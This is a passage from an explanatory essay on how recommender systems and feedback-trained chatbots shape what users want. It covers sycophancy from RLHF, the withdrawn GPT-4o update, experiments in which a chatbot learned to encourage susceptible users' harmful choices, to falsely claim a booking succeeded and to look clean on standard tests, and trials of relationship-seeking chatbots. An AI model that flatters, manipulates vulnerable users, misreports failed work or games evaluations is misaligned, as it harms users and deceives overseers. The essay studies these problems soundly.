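Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases in which a system can permanently change a person. If the best average score the system can get after changing her is higher than the best it can get by leaving her as she is, then changing her becomes the optimal policy once the system plans far enough ahead. This holds however much score the system loses at first, because a lasting advantage eventually outweighs any initial loss.

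Judging every step by Bob's initial preferences keeps him away from conspiracy content only if he has ordinary views when the system learns what he wants. In that case each exposure counts −100, so the system shows him none. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, each exposure counts +100, so the system keeps showing him the content. If he later lost interest in conspiracies, the system would draw him back in against his wishes at the time. Asking him again every few months might not help, because he would ask for more of the same as long as he remained a conspiracy theorist. Tom's app has a similar problem if its records begin in June.

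Following a person's initial preferences can also lead a system to change that person. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, even if it will not make him happy. An assistant encourages him until he succeeds. Once he is a poet, he hates the life, but the assistant still follows his initial preferences and keeps him writing poetry.

Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematics can also describe influence that looks desirable. Suppose the system is a running coach and Bob hates exercise. His first run counts −100, and the later ones count +100 to the keen runner he has become. Many people would now side with the later Bob, even if they favored the Bob with ordinary views in the first example. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the difference must depend on something they don't include, such as whether he ends up healthier or better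 informed, or how the system changed his mind.

### Eight objectives and how each fails

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. For each one, the table shows whose judgement it follows, how a system pursuing it would treat Bob if he started with ordinary views, and the objective's main weakness.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
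|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converted, if the horizon is longer than two steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Converted, even with a single step | Ignores everyone the person was before |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Locks in early preferences, good or bad |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have become without the system | Left alone | Cannot aim for anything better than that course |
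| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if he changes only as he would have without the system | Left alone | Rules out welcome changes too |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Left alone | Misses later harm and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Depends on the version | Somebody has to decide which version is right |
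| ParetoUD | Every version he could become | Left alone | May permit nothing but inaction |

The last of these is the paper's own proposal. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability": every version of the person must find the policy at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system may pick any that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. The Bob with ordinary views objects to any exposure, so the system has to leave him alone. A running coach would also have to leave him alone under this rule, because the Bob who hates exercise would object to the first run.

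Five of the eight objectives leave Bob alone, but some of those would also prevent a tutor or a therapist from doing any good, so leaving Bob alone is not enough to recommend an objective. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between systems that rarely influence anybody and systems that rest on a contestable judgement about which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends who are changing without a theory of how to do it.

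Shortening the horizon is an appealing fix, since Bob is safe from a system that plans only one or two steps ahead. It rules out some kinds of influence entirely, because a system that plans five posts ahead cannot learn a strategy that takes 20 posts to work. A shorter horizon also leaves less time for the gains from influence to exceed the losses.

But a short horizon can also hide harm. Suppose a user values an ordinary post at 2 and a clickbait post at 3, but once clickbait has disappointed her, she values further clickbait at only 1. A system that looks one post ahead chooses clickbait. Over five posts, clickbait gives 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 and ordinary posts give 10, so a system with a longer horizon would avoid showing her only clickbait. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A short horizon also doesn't help Bob if he is already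 a conspiracy theorist, because he values the next exposure at +100.

### Wants that fit what is on offer

Philosophers discussed wants of this kind long before recommender systems existed. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He calls a preference adaptive when a person has, without noticing, stopped wanting what he cannot have. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to be content and from learning by experience. One sign of adaptation is that the preference reverses when the options do. Somebody who prefers the country while he lives there, the city once he has moved, and the country again when he moves back has probably adapted each time, since a preference learned from trying both would stay the same wherever he lived.

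In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Indian women who put up with violence at home, or with lower pay than men for harder work, partly because they had come to see it as normal. If their welfare consisted in getting what they wanted, there would be little to put right. Nussbaum therefore proposes judging how well people live by what they are able to do and be, such as being healthy and safe from assault. This is close to an objective-list theory, and it would let a platform conclude that something had gone wrong with Bob even though he approves.

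Bob does not fit Elster's description exactly. Like the fox, he and Tom changed without deciding to. But the fox adapts to a lack of grapes, whereas Bob and Tom acquired new wants because a system gave them so much of one thing.

Elster's sign is also hard to look for on a social media platform. When Gauthier and colleagues switched off X's algorithm, opinions did not move back, but many users still followed accounts they had discovered through it. Because their options had not returned to what they were before, the result does not settle whether they had learned something or adapted. A proper removal test would also have to restore their old lists of accounts.

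Discounting preferences because they have adapted risks dismissing too many. Everyone's wants adapt to circumstances, and a person who takes up new pursuits after losing the use of her legs has not deceived herself. Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal should decide which ones are.

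### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin propose that recommenders use appraisals of this sort, which they call meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. A guilty pleasure, for example, is something a person likes but wishes she didn't. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would rather like them, because he feels he is missing out. People also care about how their preferences change. Somebody might be glad to discover opera through a friend or a book, but resent learning that an app had steered her towards it to keep her subscribed.

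If a recommender could predict how a video would affect a user's tastes, it could get her consent before showing it. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content beforehand. The recommender could also show her what it has inferred about her tastes, for example that she likes musicals from the 1970s, and let her say whether that is right.

For Tom, this would mean asking him in January whether he would like to become a football fan. If he says yes, because his colleagues talk constantly about football, his new taste is welcome and penalizing it would be a mistake. If he says no, his clicks in June don't justify changing his taste. This method gives a better answer than the random baseline because it depends on what Tom says he wants, not on the platform's mix of videos.

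It would be hard to put into practice. The app would have to forecast how its videos would affect Tom in particular, and the method for doing so has been tried only on simulated users. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 framework doesn't fully capture the idea either. They acknowledge that its reward functions score what happens at each step but cannot directly score a change from one reward function to another as good or bad.

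People can also protect themselves to some extent. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model users who know that a feed influences them and consume less from it. In the model, they can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions and still get some value from the platform. To do so, they must notice that their opinions are shifting, which Elster's fox fails to do.

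The most serious objection is that a system can shape meta-preferences too. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could first change what a user wants to want, then get her sincere consent to the other changes it makes. Bob the conspiracy theorist would probably say that he is glad to have learned the truth, and approve of how he learned it. Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. For example, a new fast-food restaurant may change what somebody wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they say that nobody knows how easily a recommender could change such wishes.

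Relying on what people said before the system could influence them brings back the problem of initial preferences. A teenager who tells an app that she never wants to take an interest in politics should be able to change her mind, and the app may show her some of the things that change it.

A platform could test how stable these answers are by asking new users how they would like their tastes to develop, randomly assigning them to different feeds, and asking again after six months. If the groups' tastes have diverged but they still give similar answers about which tastes they want to have, those answers are some check on what the feed has done. If the answers have diverged too, a user's later consent is little better as evidence than her clicks.

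## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Chatbot developers can ask people to compare two answers or press a thumbs-up button, and then use these judgements in training. People like to hear that they are right, so they may approve of an answer just because it agrees with them. AI researchers call excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy. Ratings can therefore mislead, even though they come from people who have read the answer and seem to be better evidence than the clicks a feed relies on.

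### From ratings to a chatbot

A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such picks to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the scores predict which one a person would pick. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly.

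The reward model usually relies on a version of the choice rule described earlier. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, a person prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she was right to cancel on a friend an hour before dinner. An honest answer gives her help worth 3 and no pleasure. A flattering answer gives her help worth 1 and pleasure worth 3. If she judges them by their totals, she prefers the flattering answer about 73 per cent of the time. She would prefer an answer with help worth 4 and no flattery just as often. The reward model scores both of these answers one point above the first, just as the robot's log was the same for both cows.

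Having a user compare two answers solves part of the cow problem, because effort and the outside option cancel out, as they did in Prescott and colleagues' maze. Her choice still depends on m + f, where m is now the value of the help and f is the pleasure of hearing that she was right.

Training can then make a chatbot flatter people more often than they prefer flattery. A common version of this training includes a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. When there are only two possible answers, this version multiplies the odds of the flattering one by exp(d/τ), where d is how much higher that answer scores and τ is the strength of the penalty. If the original model flattered people 20 per cent of the time and d is 1, training raises that to 65 per cent when τ is 0.5 and to 93 per cent when τ is 0.25.

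Training on approval would remove flattery if people marked it down. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy grows when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the original model's high-scoring ones. This condition may often hold. According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), an earlier study led by Mrinank Sharma found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants, and that people's comparisons tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones.

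### Bait inside the answer

A farmer can stop offering pellets and still milk the cow. A developer can likewise cut compliments from a chatbot's answer, but when a user asks whether she was right, "yes" is both the flattery and the advice, so the developer can't remove one and keep the other.

She also rates the answer after reading it, when it may already have changed her mind. Suppose she is 60 per cent sure beforehand that she was right, and assumes that the chatbot agrees with 80 per cent of people who are right and 20 per cent of people who are wrong. If it agrees with her, she should then be 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or about 86 per cent, sure. If it in fact agrees with everybody, its agreement is no evidence that she was right and she should still be at 60 per cent, but she rates the answer with the extra confidence it gave her.

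*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a rule while interacting with a chatbot. A popular chatbot's default answers made them more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. Carroll and colleagues' account of influenced preferences also covers such changes in belief.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The balance between these signals shapes how the model behaves.

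The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model through its standard test questions, and it generally did well. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use them, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers'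 unease and released the model.

The A/B test could not have settled the matter, because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the company had just trained the model to earn. A farmer would make the same mistake by offering cows feed pellets at milking and then counting their visits to find out whether they liked being milked.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

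OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and blamed a combination of changes, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. It does show that a company can decide within days to withdraw a chatbot that did well with the users who tried it.

### Simulated users who were easy to please

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what might happen if a developer trained a chatbot directly on such ratings. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and give the thumbs up or down. They then trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new ones and repeated the process.

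In one setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. It learned to do so within a few rounds. In a more realistic version, only some users were susceptible, and their descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

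A chatbot can win the most approval by treating users differently. Suppose 20 users in 1,000 give a thumbs-up only for encouragement and the other 980 only for sound advice. A chatbot that encourages everybody gets 20 thumbs-up, one that encourages nobody gets 980, and one that can tell the two groups apart gets all 1,000. On average, the behaviour of this third chatbot would look almost as good as that of the second. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the chatbot trained on a user base in which 2 per cent were susceptible.

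The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only in part. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In a setting where the chatbot tried to book travel and failed, this stopped it from falsely claiming that the booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

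The users were all simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them easy to exploit. The experiments show what this kind of training can produce if such users exist, but don't measure how common they are.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) later studied real users in *Who's in Charge?*, using software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace her own value judgements or lead her to act against her values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution or scripted romantic messages word for word. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

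In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got thumbs-up ratings more often than average. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably give these conversations lower scores. Sharma and colleagues note that the high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, not just a short-term preference. Their data do not show that Claude learned to single out susceptible people, but a developer who trained on these ratings alone would reward some of the behaviour that Williams and colleagues simulated.

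### What flattering answers do to people

The most direct experiments on how flattery affects people come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how common flattery was. Across 11 models, AI endorsed what users had done or planned 49 per cent more often than people did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, all from people the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

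They then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined they had written one of four such posts and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One of these also varied whether the answer was warm and chatty or neutral, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

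| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated the answer as high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

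People also trusted the flattering adviser's competence and morals more. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattery. This may be because the flattering answers mentioned the other person and her point of view less often.

A friendly tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make up, so the effect came from the agreement rather than the warmth. People who believed an AI had written the answer trusted it less and thought it was worse, but it influenced them just as much.

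The comparison overstates the effect of flattery alone. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint) reports that the critical chatbot in the live experiment was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of each difference may therefore come from people being pushed towards guilt, or disliking a chatbot that scolded them. No one established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been correct.

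*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison, a neutral chatbot that offered several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. In the study, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, then chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They mostly said that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

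In a separate trial, 1,364 people either talked to one of the three chatbots every other day for three weeks or used none. Those with the flattering chatbot felt better after each conversation than those with the neutral one. But at the end they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and the two groups' emotional well-being did not differ. These harms are small, and the researchers chose topics where agreement was likely to be unwise. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the popular chatbot served people better.

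### When approval is weak evidence

Bernheim and Rangel would let an observer disregard a choice if the chooser misperceived her options, as people who are flattered often do. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and according to the preprint, people who used the critical chatbot described it that way about as often. A user who wants an outside opinion but gets her own back is mistaken about what she is rating.

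Somebody who wants comfort is in a different position. If the woman who cancelled dinner knows that she behaved badly and just wants a kind word, she is not mistaken to prefer a kind answer. A hedonist would count her relief as part of her welfare. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports online discussions in which some ChatGPT users credited its validation with improving their mental health. Others had stopped trusting its praise because it praised everything.

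Ratings are also much better evidence in some tasks than in others. If programmers give a thumbs-up to 90 per cent of answers whose code works and 10 per cent of those whose code fails, a thumbs-up multiplies the odds that the code works by nine. If people approve of 70 per cent of honest answers about their quarrels and 80 per cent of flattering ones, a thumbs-up makes it slightly less likely that the answer was honest. Programmers can run the code before they rate it, but someone asking about a quarrel with a friend can't check the advice until they next see the friend. Thumbs-down ratings are probably more reliable than thumbs-up ratings in both cases, and OpenAI still considers them useful because they usually mean something went wrong.

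### Training on other signals

Developers no longer rely on approval alone. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. Sycophancy was twice as common when the user had objected to something Claude wrote (18 per cent against 9).

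Anthropic then wrote practice conversations about relationships in which the user objects in these ways. For each, Claude produced two answers, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. Unlike a user, the grader had no personal stake in the quarrel and no reason to reward an answer for taking the user's side. To test the result, Anthropic had new models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other personal topics.

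This is encouraging, though the developer ran the tests and a Claude model graded the results. Several other things also changed between the two versions, so Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the drop. The method also replaces the user's standard with the developer's, which is an improvement only if Anthropic's principles describe good advice.

Academic researchers have tried other signals. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the reward into five parts, including one for factual correctness and one for holding a position under pressure. This reduced sycophancy in all five models they trained, by up to 17 percentage points on one outside test. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses no human ratings. The model answers the same question several times, and a formula scores the answers against one another. The experiments suggest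 that sycophancy falls because the formula gives rarer answers a higher reward. Rare answers can be wrong, so such a method needs separate accuracy checks.

Training against agreement can go too far. A good assistant should change its answer when a user points out a real mistake, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that models trained to resist pressure may lose some of that ability. Warmth is also hard to separate from agreement. Cheng and colleagues could vary the two separately because they wrote the answers in advance, but Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work in which three of them found that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic.

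Warning users helps somewhat. In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), users who knew that a chatbot might be flattering them were much less likely to become convinced of something false, but some still did.

Developers could also ask people whether an answer was too agreeable, as well as whether they liked it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated chatbots for sycophancy easily distinguished those designed to flatter from those designed not to. The difference was 2.3 standard deviations, although subtler flattery would be harder to spot.

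A later rating might help too, and after the GPT-4o episode OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In Sharma and colleagues' study, some people who had sent messages written by Claude came to regret it, saying things such as "it wasn't me", and a later rating would capture that regret. But most of those who had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed went on believing them, and would presumably still give Claude's responses a thumbs-up. For them, a developer would need evidence that does not depend on their opinion of the advice, such as whether they have fallen out with their friends.

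## A month of conversations with AI built to seek a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for a month and separately measured how much they liked a chatbot, how attached they became to it, and their wellbeing. The researchers did this because a rating collected after one conversation can't show whether a user will still like the chatbot after twenty, or whether talking to it does her any good.

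### Five versions of one model

The researchers made five versions of the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B, which differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences, confided in the user and showed interest in them.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and revises them in a series of layers before it picks the next word. Kirk and colleagues had AI models write pairs of replies to the same message, one written to befriend the user and one written to keep a distance. An algorithm learned another list of numbers, called a steering vector, from nearly 16,000 such examples. Adding this vector to the activations at one layer made the friendly reply more likely, and subtracting it made the distant one more likely.

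The five steering levels run from −1 to +1. Suppose one activation is 2.0 and the matching number in the steering vector is 0.4. Adding the whole vector gives 2.4, adding half gives 2.2, subtracting half gives 1.8 and subtracting all of it gives 1.6. At level 0 nothing is added, so the activation stays at 2.0 and the model behaves as usual.

A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but participants could have overridden it by asking for a different style. In simulated conversations where users did this, models given written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. In a separate test with 297 people, ratings of how much the model sought a relationship rose steadily with the steering level, and its replies stayed coherent.

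Steering also made the model more sycophantic. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 per cent at −1.5 to 89 per cent at +1.5, a slightly wider range of steering than the trial used. People who got the friendlier versions therefore probably got more flattery, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

### Twenty weekday conversations

The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and race. Each talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the version, the type of topic (either personal and emotional matters or UK policy debates) and whether the chatbot could use summaries of earlier conversations. They paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week. Of those who started, 1,820 reached the final session.

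A second study gave 1,506 other people a single session, with the same random assignments, and questioned them again a month later. Participants were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so comparisons between the studies are weaker than comparisons within either.

After every conversation, people in the main trial rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was. Once a week, they also said how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended, a feeling Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. The table compares the two friendlier versions of the chatbot with the two more distant ones, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

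| Measure | Friendlier minus distant |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 |
| Likeable | +5.44 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.34 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

These differences are modest. Appeal, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at +0.5 and were lower at +1, where some people may have found the display of emotion excessive. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model matched a level of about 0.28, not far below the peak at +0.5.

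Memory mattered much less. People noticed when the chatbot remembered them and saw it as slightly more of a friend, but they did not like it more. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Repeated conversations also did more than personalisation to change how close these people felt to the chatbot and how useful they thought it was.

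### What a first impression overstates

In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the friendlier versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points between the first session and the last, while ratings of the distant ones rose by 0.19 per session, or about 3.6 points. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people finding the distant versions more engaging over time.

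Developers usually collect preferences after single conversations, when friendliness has its greatest advantage. Kirk and colleagues therefore argue that these ratings overestimate how much people will approve of friendliness in the long run. A developer who relied on the first session would put its advantage at 11 points, but the average over the month was 7.4.

People found the friendlier versions more engaging in both the first and the twentieth session, though the gap was smaller by the twentieth. A developer who waited until then would have made the same choice as one who relied on the first session. If both trends had continued, the gap would have closed after about 11 more sessions, but ratings might equally have levelled off before then.

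Asking a different question would have helped more than waiting. The friendlier versions were no more helpful overall than the less friendly ones, and this did not change significantly over the month.

### A brief lift in mood

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Emotional health was the same with the friendlier versions as with the distant ones (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health was 0.04 standard deviations higher with the friendlier versions, which was not statistically significant (−0.02 to 0.10).

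The result for emotional health is fairly precise. Its interval narrowly excludes even a benefit as small as the 0.060 that Allcott and colleagues found for a longer break from Facebook.

The topic of conversation made a small difference. After a month, the emotional health of people who discussed personal matters was 0.06 standard deviations lower than that of people who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the personal group did about as well and the policy group did better by 0.09 standard deviations. (The confidence interval given for the 0.09 figure, 0.08 to 0.25, does not fit it, so one of them is probably a mistake.) Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful.

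The policy group's gain also qualifies the claim in the paper's summary that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit, since debating policy with a chatbot may have helped. The trial provides stronger evidence for the narrower claim that making the chatbot friendlier did not improve participants' health on average.

Participants who discussed emotional topics recorded their mood before and after each conversation, and the friendlier versions of the AI left them 2.53 points more positive than the distant ones. This benefit shrank over the month. A hedonist would still count it as a gain in welfare, even if it doesn't show up in a questionnaire on depression.

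### Is it wanting without liking?

Kirk and colleagues interpret the trial as evidence that wanting diverged from liking. People came to like the friendlier versions somewhat less, yet they grew sadder about parting from them and wanted AI companionship more.

Over the month as a whole, the friendlier versions were both more appealing and harder to part from. Both effects peaked at the same level of friendliness, as they would if people missed what they had enjoyed. The case that appeal and separation distress diverged therefore rests on changes over time. Separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the friendlier ones. The reported slopes imply that the gap in distress between friendlier and distant versions widened by about 3 points between the first week and the last, which was only just significant. Distress rose mainly in the final week,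 when everyone was about to lose daily access to the chatbot.

Both halves of the comparison also rely on self-reports. Separation distress stands in for wanting, but someone can be sad that a pleasant holiday is over without craving another. The researchers assigned the chatbot sessions and paid for them, so the trial can't show whether participants would have sought out the chatbot themselves, just as an observer can't learn whether a cow would come to the robot by herself if staff lead her there every weekday.

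The question about future companionship comes closer to measuring wanting. The friendlier versions affected people's answers after a month of use, but not a month after a single session. Still, an intention is a forecast of what someone will do, and people who try something new and find it more pleasant than they expected will also intend to do it again, which isn't necessarily a problem.

One measure did require people to give something up. At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to their chatbot, which took extra time for no extra pay, or leave at once. The 44 per cent who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress than the others (65.6 against 35.9), so the choice seems to reflect attachment to some extent.

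But the friendlier versions did not get significantly more goodbyes overall. The rate was highest for the moderately friendly version and was also raised for the most distant one. Of those who said goodbye to the most distant version, 16 per cent felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions. Some people may also have said goodbye out of politeness. A month with a friendlier version made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, which would make politeness seem more fitting.

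The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session. Growing attachment would produce this result, but the people in the two studies may have differed to begin with.

To look for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, Kirk and colleagues fitted each participant's trends in liking and separation distress.

| | Distress rising | Distress falling |
|---|---|---|
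| Liking rising | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking falling | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23 per cent in the lower left as showing signals of dependency. They estimate that one more person fell into this group for every 23 who got a friendlier version instead of a distant one. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that the group included roughly 25 per cent of people with friendlier versions and 21 per cent of those with distant ones. Most of the people in the group would therefore have been there with a distant chatbot too. The estimate rose to one more in every 11 when they compared friendlier versions discussing emotional topics with distant versions discussing policy.

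The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a participant whose liking fell by half a point counts the same as one who came to dread the sessions. Over the month, 59 per cent of participants (the sum of the top row) came to like their chatbot more. For most participants, then, these figures show no sign of wanting something they no longer enjoyed.

Ordinary friendship could produce a similar pattern, because novelty fades while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues reply that a deepening friendship should also make people feel better understood, whereas their participants felt less understood each week, especially with the friendlier versions. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people felt slightly more understood by their chatbot as time passed, and the increase was steeper with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. The two trials used different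 models and questions, so Kirk and colleagues' reply may hold for some chatbots and not for others.

To test wanting better, the researchers could keep every version available for another month, without pay or reminders, and record who came back. They could then make people wait before each conversation, for one minute in some weeks and ten in others, much as an experimenter adds weight to a gate that an animal must push open. If people waited longer for the friendlier versions but enjoyed the conversations no more, they would want those versions more without liking them more, which is the distinction that matters for the cow and her pellets.

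The trial's evidence about welfare does not depend on how that test would turn out. A month with the friendlier versions made people more inclined to seek AI companionship, with no matching gain in their emotional or social health. An observer who inferred from this inclination that the month had done them good would have been wrong, as far as the questionnaires could detect.

### Trials that found benefits

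Following advice is another choice that can look like evidence of benefit. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of the first group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. Talking about a problem had lowered their well-being for a time.

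*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews other experiments, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief was temporary and seemed to come from feeling heard. In another study it describes, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a companion chatbot. Participants had briefly met their human partners beforehand, which may have given the humans an advantage.

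These results are compatible with Kirk and colleagues' results because each experiment compares the chatbot with a different alternative. A companion chatbot can be better than an evening of YouTube but worse than an evening with a friend. Kirk's team mainly compared friendly chatbots with distant ones, and that comparison could not show a benefit that both kinds provided.

Apps designed to improve well-being have produced more lasting gains. The same review reports that students who had a wellness companion for six weeks improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students not assigned one. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports benefits from a randomised trial of such an app, called Flourish, at several institutions. When asked what using it was like, 58 per cent of participants mentioned better overall well-being without prompting. The two accounts may describe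 the same trial, so they should not count as two findings. Kirk and colleagues limit their conclusions to general-purpose AI that people use for emotional support, rather than AI trained for therapy.

### A year of use and two weeks without it

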